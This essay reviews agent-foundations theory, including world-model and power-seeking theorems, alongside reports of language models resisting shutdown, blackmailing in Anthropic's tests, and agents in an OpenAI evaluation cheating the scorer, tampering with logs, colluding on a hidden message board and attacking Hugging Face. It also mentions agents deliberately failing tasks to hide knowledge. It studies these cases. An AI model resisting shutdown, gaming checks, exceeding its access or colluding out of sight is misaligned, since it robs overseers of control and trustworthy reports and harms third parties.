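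Nayebi also replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average, which is easier to measure. But the new bound on the average error has a term that is always at least as large as the average failure rate, no matter how long the goals are. An agent that fails 90% of the time on average might therefore have no useful model, whereas under the original theorem long goals could compensate for a 90% failure rate as long as it applied to every goal.

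Nayebi notes that every theorem of this type is limited because nothing forces an agent to distinguish situations that its goals never test. Competence in a set of tasks is therefore evidence about the agent's model only for the parts of the environment that those tasks involve.

### A model with no known location or use

The theorem is unusually durable because it is about agents in general. It applies equally to a transformer, a recurrent network and a hand-written program. A change in AI design would make it irrelevant only if the new systems were not competent at long and varied goals, and developers are trying to build systems that are. The theorem is also precise enough that researchers can use an agent's measured failure rate to calculate how wrong its implicit model can be.

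The theorem's conclusion is modest, though. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* describes how loosely researchers use the term "world model", which can refer to a video generator, a learned simulator or a predictor of future observations. Even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly, and the theorem uses the term in this sense. The information is present in the agent's choices, but the agent may not use it to plan.

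The proof also does not show where in a network the information is. Interpretability researchers study internal activity, and have found, for example, representations of the board inside a network trained on a game. Richens and colleagues use only the policy, so they can analyse a system whose weights are secret. Their method can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent may represent its environment well but plan badly. The method also has to estimate the probability of each combination of state, action and next state separately. With twenty states and five actions, there are 2,000 combinations, and an environment described by 100 yes-or-no variables has about 10³⁰ states.

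For alignment, the theorem's largest omission is that it doesn't infer the agent's goal. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a goal, so they have to assume that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. An agent that deliberately failed some tasks to hide what it knew would break this assumption, and the procedure could return a false model.

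Richens and colleagues are more hopeful about safety. Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and human engineers may be unable to build one. The theorem suggests that they could extract it from the agent, and that it would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. This would be valuable if the agent cooperates, but otherwise the developers would first have to solve the safety problem that the model was supposed to help with.

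### Does a theory of agents have to be exact?

The theorem is also a test case for an older dispute about agent foundations. "Realism about rationality" is the view that there is a precise theory of rational agents to discover, comparable to a theory in physics. The opposite view is that theories of rationality will never be more exact than historians' explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, disagreed about how much depends on which view is right.

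Shah observed that people build complicated things in layers, each of which lets them ignore the ones below. A Python programmer can rely on x + y to give the sum, but in C the same expression can go wrong if the numbers are too large, so the programmer has to keep the lower layer in mind. Shah concluded that a theory can support further layers only if its predictions are extremely precise and accurate. A vaguer theory can still support conclusions about its immediate subject, as when biologists infer from evolution that overuse of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. He doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to support several layers, and he thought agent foundations was too far from machine learning to be useful without such layers.

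Demski replied that even reproductive fitness, which is hard to capture in an equation, supports further theory, such as explaining why animals help their relatives. He also questioned whether confidence in a system has to come from exact prediction. In computer security, engineers usually don't need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relied on one would be less secure. They look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

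Shah replied that those assumptions must be about the system that developers actually build. If the theory of rationality is imprecise and the system is at least one layer further up, even stating the right assumptions will be hard, and being confident in them will be nearly impossible.

The world-model theorem has the form that Demski wanted, a short list of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. The assumption about the agent also meets Shah's demand, because researchers can measure competence on the system itself, but the assumptions about the environment don't. A language model agent that works with email and websites sees only part of its environment, which keeps changing, and it can't return to the state before it sent a message. The 2026 extensions relax the assumption that the agent sees its whole environment, but both still use a finite environment with fixed probabilities.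 The assumptions fit a simulated test environment or a board game much better than they fit the internet. On present evidence, Shah's rejoinder is right about the setting in which companies deploy agents, though it is the description of the world that fails there, not the theory of rationality.

In another respect, the theorem counts against Shah's pessimism. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, riceissa (2020) separates three things a theory of agents might provide: clearer concepts, a way to build an agent from first principles, and a way to analyse any agent someone else has built. Wentworth replied that he was mainly working towards the third and expected it to be possible. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought it too ambitious because no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. She said a theory would need some constraints on how the agent was designed.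 The theorem avoids her objection by making assumptions about what the agent can achieve instead of how it works, but it gives only one kind of fact about the agent.

David Manheim, also replying to riceissa, gave a different account of what precision is for. He said that every move to a more abstract description loses some accuracy, and that a precise theory lets people calculate how much. In the theorem, the failure rate δ makes this calculation possible. A theorem about perfect agents alone wouldn't cover real agents that fall short, but here the error grows by a known amount.

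### The missing bridge to real systems

A more general complaint is that agent foundations has never connected its idealised models to real systems. In an online exchange, one critic compared the field to string theory, which tries to explain elementary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. The critic asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems and said the field had persistently failed to produce any.

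A researcher in the field answered with the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those a shorter program can produce. The researcher had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at predicting data generated this way without extra training, and reported that they apparently did. The researcher admitted that the connection was loose. Many theories of language models would lead someone to expect the same result, since the models are good at continuing many kinds of patterns.

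The world-model theorem could provide a stricter test. Researchers could train an agent without an explicit model in a simulated environment with known probabilities, measure its failure rate at goals of different depths, and compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The theorem guarantees that the error stays within the bound if every assumption holds, so researchers would learn more from cases that slightly violate one. For example, they could make a few actions irreversible, or let the probabilities drift during the test, and see how quickly the estimates got worse. A gradual decline in accuracy would give some reason to apply the theorem to agents outside the laboratory, while a sudden decline would support Shah.

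## Power-seeking theorems and tests of shutdown resistance

The world-model theorem shows what an agent must know, given the goals it can achieve, while power-seeking theorems concern what an agent is likely to do when its goal is unknown. They formalise instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to share a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these aims help with so many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the idea in 2012.

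Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have suggested that worries about such machines come from treating machines as if they were human. A theorem can address part of this criticism, because its assumptions don't have to include any human-like drive.

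### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at a machine learning conference in 2021) studies an agent in a finite Markov decision process. The agent always sees which state it is in and follows an optimal policy for a reward function that gives each state a number. The researchers ask how many reward functions would make a given action optimal, instead of picking a single one.

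Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and settle in any of three others. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each outcome has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the best outcome and remains there, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

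The theorem holds without random draws because it counts the ways to rearrange a given reward function. For example, any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. The general theorem applies to two sets of long-run outcomes if relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining options. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since shutdown is usually a single outcome and staying on leads to many, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward will tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

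They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards, V\* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that leads directly to A, B or C has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

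The optimal action in these environments is usually, but not always, the one that seeks power. In one of the paper's examples, an action with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative has a power of 2/3 and is optimal for the other two thirds. The first action keeps more options open but takes longer to reach most goals.

### What the three in four depends on

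The figure depends first on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose staying on leads to a waiting state, from which the agent can move to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the waiting state with shutdown. Each is better half the time, so the agent no longer tends to stay on, even though the same outcomes are available.

Instrumental convergence also depends on what goals can be about. Suppose an agent presses "off" or "on", and then presses one of three further buttons. After "on", these lead to A, B and C. After "off", they do nothing. If a goal can give a different value to every sequence of button presses, three sequences start with "on" and three with "off", so staying on is best in only half of all cases. Turner has made the same point about goals that refer to an agent's own actions. Instrumental convergence therefore needs some restriction on goals,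 as does the claim that a system is an agent.

Finally, the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. If 99 of every 100 agents produced by a training method ranked shutting down on request highest, staying on would be optimal only for the other one, however many rearrangements favored it. They add that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained agents are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

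### Agents that fall short of optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting leads to shutdown, a rearrangement of that setting leads to staying on. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then within each family of rearranged settings

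(settings that favour staying on) ≥ n × (settings that favour shutdown)

In the four-outcome case, n is 3 because one can swap shutdown's top reward with the reward for A, B or C. This gives the three-to-one ratio directly, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only that shutdown would not be optimal for more reward assignments than avoiding shutdown.

The result covers agents that settle for a good enough outcome and agents that learn by trial and error which option pays best. It also covers a procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the four outcomes at random. This procedure has no goal but still stays on three times out of four, so the theorem is about how many outcomes involve staying on and how many involve shutdown. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that chooses shutdown whatever its setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

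Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show that the theorem's prediction depends on which choices the settings affect. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down leads to death. A procedure that ranks the five actions by their immediate rewards will choose one of the four fatal actions under most settings. A procedure that ranks the situations it could end up in will tend to climb down, because far more situations are available to a living player. A researcher who doesn't know what a trained system's choices respond to therefore can't tell whether the theorem predicts survival or death.

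DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the game's first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. Go-Explore searches much more thoroughly and can find distant rooms and return to them, so changing the rewards can send it almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once reinforcement learning reaches a certain level. In their view, the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to resist their designers.

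### Training does not draw goals at random

Two years later, Turner rejected this use of the theorems in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where he calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. He blames the mistake on the common idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. In the modern methods he discusses, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's weights. The network's goals, if it has any, depend on the inductive bias of training, so counting possible goals fails here for the same reason that unweighted counts fail in the dispute about scheming.

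In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to take training into account. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these goals at random. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

Turner objected that networks don't learn a random goal from the set that fits the training rewards either. His example was a network trained to move a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network often headed for that corner, and sometimes for the cheese. Very few of the goals in the set would lead to this behaviour, but Turner had predicted something close to it beforehand by considering which behaviour training had reinforced.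 Krakovna replied that her assumptions could predict power-seeking without predicting everything a network does, because power would help it reach the corner, the cheese and most other goals. Turner accepted that the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but still doubted that they describe real networks.

Turner is right that the three in four figure can't be the probability that a trained model resists shutdown, because developers don't choose goals at random. Krakovna's reply still supports the weaker claim that a network has a reason to resist if it ends up pursuing any outcome that shutdown would prevent. This claim doesn't depend on counting goals, and neither does *The Shutdown Problem*, which proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause shutdown, even to their own detriment. But such theorems apply only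 to systems with reasonably stable preferences, and researchers dispute whether language models have them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges for power-seeking theorems and uses Turner's as one of two main cases.

Turner's reservations are also limited in scope. His essay is about models that learn mostly by predicting text, with light reinforcement learning afterwards, and his remaining worries include AI agents that people direct at large projects. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on whether it achieves outcomes, with extended reasoning, Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it. Developers have since moved toward this kind of training.

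### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI systems, first reported tests of shutdown resistance in language models in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The models had to answer a series of simple questions on a computer. Partway through, they received a notice that asking for the next question would run a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

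The latest version of the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. The rate varied substantially between models and changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Palisade was surprised that the models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

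*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates this finding from the stronger claims that some leading future systems will probably resist in some situations unless developers intervene substantially, and that they will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Resisting shutdown to finish a short quiz is very different from resisting when the result would be a catastrophe. Some resistance may even be desirable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot that ought to protect itself from deactivation.

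In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment and concluded from the model's written reasoning that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown had priority over the task, the model no longer resisted.

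The two teams disagree less than this suggests. A member of Palisade's team replied that both sides attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive. There is still dispute over how ambiguous the original instructions were. One reader compared the situation to a maths quiz whose rules say that if someone comes to take your pen, you should let them. Few people would conclude that they should hide the pen to finish the quiz.

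Even if ambiguity explains the whole effect, the result fits a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task. In the general form, a model would acquire a lasting tendency in training to preserve itself whatever the task. The experiments support the narrow form for some models, but they are little evidence for the general form because every model had an unfinished task.

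The narrow form is also hard to refute. If the model's goal is to finish the questions, agent theory predicts resistance. If its goal is to follow the most important instruction, the theory predicts resistance under an unclear prompt and compliance under a clear one. A theorist who chooses the goal after seeing the results can explain both of Gemini's responses. Predicting them would require knowing beforehand how the model weighs competing instructions, which depends on its training.

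### Blackmail under pressure

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested a wider range of harmful behaviour by giving models considerable autonomy and putting obstacles in the way of their goals. According to an excerpt from the study in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to act in ways that companies associate with insider threats, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. In the blackmail scenario, the model could use the threat to prevent an imminent event. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

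Models from several providers showed the behaviour, which suggests that it doesn't come from one company's training method. This is some evidence for an agent-level explanation, although companies train their models on similar text and by similar methods, which could also explain the pattern. The researchers set up the conflict between the model's goal and its circumstances, so the results don't show how often such conflicts will arise outside the experiment, or how often a model would create one itself.

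Anthropic described the behaviour as deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. The models' written reasoning may support that description, but the description doesn't identify a cause. A model that reasons its way to blackmail could be pursuing a stable goal of its own, following its instructions too single-mindedly, or continuing the story as a character in such a scene would. The persona account of emergent misalignment is a reason to take the last possibility seriously.

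### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

Palisade and Anthropic built their tests to see whether a predicted behaviour would occur. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was measuring something else, its agents' hacking ability, in an evaluation called ExploitGym. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

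*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer, the program that marks their attempts, to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to understand how the scorer worked. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records are not fully reliable evidence of their motive.

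This broadly fits instrumental convergence. The agents communicated, gained access to another company's systems and interfered with records, all of which can help with many goals. A reader of an essay by one of the investigators, first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped with that.

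But the apparent motive was much narrower than survival or lasting control. Agent theory would not have predicted that the scorer would be the target, but someone who knew that developers train models by scoring their outputs might well have. The incident also casts some doubt on the claim in Turner's 2024 essay that reinforcement learning had never produced a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Agents that spend days working on a scorer come fairly close to being such a system, although an evaluation score isn't the same as a training reward.

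### Comparing the agent-level and training-level accounts

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* gives a simple explanation at the level of training. Models try many strategies during training and learn to get around obstacles to their objectives, and a shutdown notice in the middle of a task is one more obstacle. This explanation does not assume that models have a goal of survival or that their goals are drawn at random from the space of goals.

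| Finding | Agent-level account | Training-level account |
|---|---|---|
| Some models interfere with shutdown to finish a task | Predicted long in advance | Expected if training rewarded getting round obstacles |
| Models differ greatly in how often they do it | No prediction | Expected if their training differed, but untested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro complies once shutdown has priority | Fits if its goal is to follow instructions | Expected of a model trained to follow instructions |
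| Instructions work less well in the system prompt | No prediction | No explanation yet |
| Agents at Hugging Face focus on the scorer | Fits if their goal is a high score | Expected if training rewarded high scores |

Agent theory deserves credit for predicting the result in the first row. As Palisade points out, researchers predicted decades ago that more capable AI systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown to achieve their objectives. They did not know that the systems would be transformers or would learn mostly from text. Critics who expected such behaviour only from machines with human-like instincts had less reason to predict it. Agent theory would deserve more credit if the behaviour had turned up by chance, but Palisade designed its tests to look for it.

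The theory did not predict which models would resist, how often, or under which wording. Turner and Tadepalli's forecast is no more specific, since it applies only after reinforcement learning reaches "a certain level". The forecast will look correct if more models begin to resist. But without a way to measure that level beforehand, it wouldn't count strongly against the forecast if most models complied, because a defender could say that they hadn't reached the level yet.

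The training-level account explains more of the table, and it gives developers something to change. But its explanations also came after the results. Nobody used the thirteen models' training records to predict their order before Palisade tested them, and outsiders don't have those records. The two accounts can both be true, because a model that is rewarded in training for overcoming obstacles to a result may come to behave as agent theory describes, at least in situations that resemble its training.

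Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by training two copies of a model to the same level of skill on long tasks, with only one copy meeting obstacles that it could get more reward by bypassing. If both copies then resisted shutdown equally often, pursuing an outcome would seem to be enough to produce resistance, as agent theory suggests. If only the copy trained with obstacles resisted, the training-level account would be the better guide.

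METR has called for similar investigations of real incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

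## Do language models have the consistent preferences that agent theory assumes?

To predict how a model will respond to a shutdown notice, a theorist has to infer its goal from its earlier choices, which works only if those choices are consistent. A model is coherent if a single utility function describes all its choices. Some theorists have argued that advanced AI must be coherent, and researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are.

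### Four conditions and a cycle

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among options fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they meet four conditions. The options can include lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
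- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples violates transitivity. Suppose it has a banana and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader can give it an apple for the banana, a cherry for the apple and a banana for the cherry. The agent then has a banana again but three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

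In what philosophers call a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off, by its own standards, than if it had refused them all. Its strategy is therefore dominated. Many alignment researchers have concluded that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and so will maximise expected utility, and that systems that do so are likely to seek resources and resist shutdown.

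### What counts as an outcome

*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) objects that coherence arguments face an old problem, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to its exact history of actions and 0 to every other history. The agent with the fruit is also a perfect maximiser if it values going round in circles, as people do when they pay to ride a roller coaster.

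The four conditions don't restrict what an outcome can be, so meeting them doesn't by itself mean that an AI system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. In a world without chance, they require little more than a ranking of outcomes without cycles, and an agent can rank its own shutdown first.

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth defends coherence arguments by letting the utility function depend only on the state of the world at a final time. Suppose an agent can move between three rooms at every step but always stays where it is. When it starts in the first room, it could go to the second but doesn't, so the first must be at least as valuable as the second. It also stays when it starts in the second, so the second must be at least as valuable as the first. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only if all three are equally valuable, in which case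 every policy is optimal.

The result no longer holds if intermediate steps can also have value, because the utility function can then assign value to staying put. Coherence therefore restricts behaviour mainly when an agent acts to bring about distant outcomes. The proof also fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, as most real agents are.

A separate question is whether advanced AI will care mainly about distant outcomes. In an online discussion, one defender of the original argument said training will make it do so, because reinforcement learning based on later results penalises strategies that go in circles. The defender cited the Hugging Face attack, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about their own histories could hardly have carried it out.

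A critic in the same discussion argued that market participants don't have to be coherent. The critic imagined a play stock market full of pupils who only want the prices to show funny numbers, and who would leave easy profits for anyone who wanted them. Another reader replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who did want profits. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) also argues that there is a pressure toward goals.

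These replies are plausible, but they don't follow from the four conditions alone. The strength of the pressure depends on what developers reward, so this agent-level argument also needs a premise from a theory of training.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley challenges an earlier step, the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Other theorems, about bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

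Critics mainly target completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. An agent with no preference might instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A small bonus can distinguish this from indifference. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets an eleventh, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

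An agent with a gap could lose a dollar by giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, then exchanging the album for the egg alone, but its preferences don't require either exchange. It can avoid this money pump by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. An agent that follows the rule under these conditions avoids every money pump that exploits gaps, although no utility function describes its preferences.

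Philosophers have also constructed money-pump arguments for the other three conditions. But Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book covers all four, assumes completeness when he argues for the others.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and concern agents that are coherent in some sense. Critics also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Another possible reply is that only an agent's actual choices matter, which is how *A simple toy coherence theorem* treats preferences. That theorem is compatible with the result in *There are no coherence theorems*, because its agent has no memory beyond the current state, while the rule that protects an agent with incomplete preferences requires a record of past offers.

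Thornley's argument shows that advanced agents could have gaps in their preferences, but not that training will produce them. Developers might even want some gaps, because a system with a gap between shutdown and continued operation might have no reason to give up anything to stay on.

### Asking models which world they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, they gave the model two descriptions and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked in both orders and combined repeated answers into a probability.

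They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and σ is 1 for both, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the first about 76% of the time.

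The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted model has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, two for each outcome. A good fit is therefore more informative here than with the utility functions in Shah's objection, which can fit anything. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* similarly suggests that behaviour is goal-directed if a utility function is the shorter way to predict it.

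As the language models became more capable, the fit improved and preference cycles became rarer. A model that chose at random between each pair would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

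Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of these values are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Larger models were more averse to having their preferences changed, but the researchers add that this doesn't show active resistance.

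### What the choices leave out

All these results rely on models' stated preferences, which the researchers acknowledge vary with framing. Larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, but averaging can hide the remaining variation. For example, a model that always answered A would look indifferent when its answers were averaged over both orders. To test whether the ranking holds outside this format, researchers would have to place the same pairs in realistic tasks, where the model has to act to get the outcome it chooses.

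The method also can't rule out preferential gaps. A model must answer A or B even if it can't compare the options, and the fitted formula can treat a gap as random variation. For example, a model might choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone 99% of the time, but over the album only 54% of the time. The formula can fit these figures by giving the album a highly variable utility. Researchers could look for gaps directly by adding small bonuses to options that a model chooses about equally often.

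One of the results suggests inconsistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum due in n months is valued at roughly its amount divided by 1 + kn. Economists have long known that this kind of discounting can reverse an agent's choice as the payments get closer. If k is 0.1, the agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at $923. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at about $455 and $480, so it plans to wait for the $1,200 but takes the $1,000 once the year has passed.

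The hyperbolic fit improved in larger models, so larger models might rank outcomes more consistently but still be liable to reverse their plans. However, the experiment covered only delays from the present and didn't test whether a model would reverse an earlier choice.

Different models' utilities also became more alike as capability increased, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pre-training data. If so, explaining why a model has particular utilities requires a theory of training, even if agent theory describes those utilities well. The results give mixed support to the idea that capable systems prefer to gain power. Models gave moderately high utility to outcomes that would increase their power without coercion, but that utility didn't change with capability. Most larger models gave very low utility to gaining power by coercion.

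### When models fail, how consistent are the failures?

*The Hot Mess of AI* tests consistency on tasks with known targets. The researchers generally ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 4 and the total error is 9 + 4 = 13. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which here is 4/13, or about 31%. A model that always made the same mistake would have an error-incoherence of zero. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent split based on the probability a model gives each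 answer.

The tests covered science, general knowledge, coding and safety, and the models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This isn't only because hard questions take longer, since longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

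Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, transformers learned to imitate a program that minimises a simple function step by step. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

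The researchers expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, only partly supports this because it is the ratio of variance to total error. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 while its variance falls from 5 to 1.5, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though the model's answers have become more consistent. The ratio can indicate which kind of failure is more common, but not whether the total amount of consistent misbehaviour is small enough to be safe.

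Inconsistent errors also don't show that a model lacks a goal. A chess player who wants to win every game can lose in many different ways. The tasks had clear targets, and the researchers believed the training objectives were reasonably well specified. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the most common kind as models become more capable.

Some inconsistency can be corrected. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number, and giving models a larger reasoning budget usually helped slightly. But an AI agent that has sent an email or deleted a file often can't undo the action to make another attempt and average the results.

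These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who combined repeated answers and so removed much of the variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures. They also asked for single-letter answers, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* found that inconsistency grew with the length of the work. A model could therefore rank 500 outcomes in a stable order and still act erratically during a long task.

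### Does capable research require a goal?

One alignment researcher has argued that sufficiently capable systems will pursue goals, regardless of what current measurements show. The researcher previously believed that language models mostly simulate writers, that they would be safe enough to use as superhuman research assistants after a little fine-tuning, and that the main danger came from heavy reinforcement learning.

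The researcher later called this a mistake. Original research keeps running into new obstacles, and a system can reliably overcome them only if it has some model of why actions lead to results and chooses actions for those results. This is already a form of goal-directedness, so two systems equally capable of such research must both have it, even if one learned mainly from text and the other mainly from reinforcement learning.

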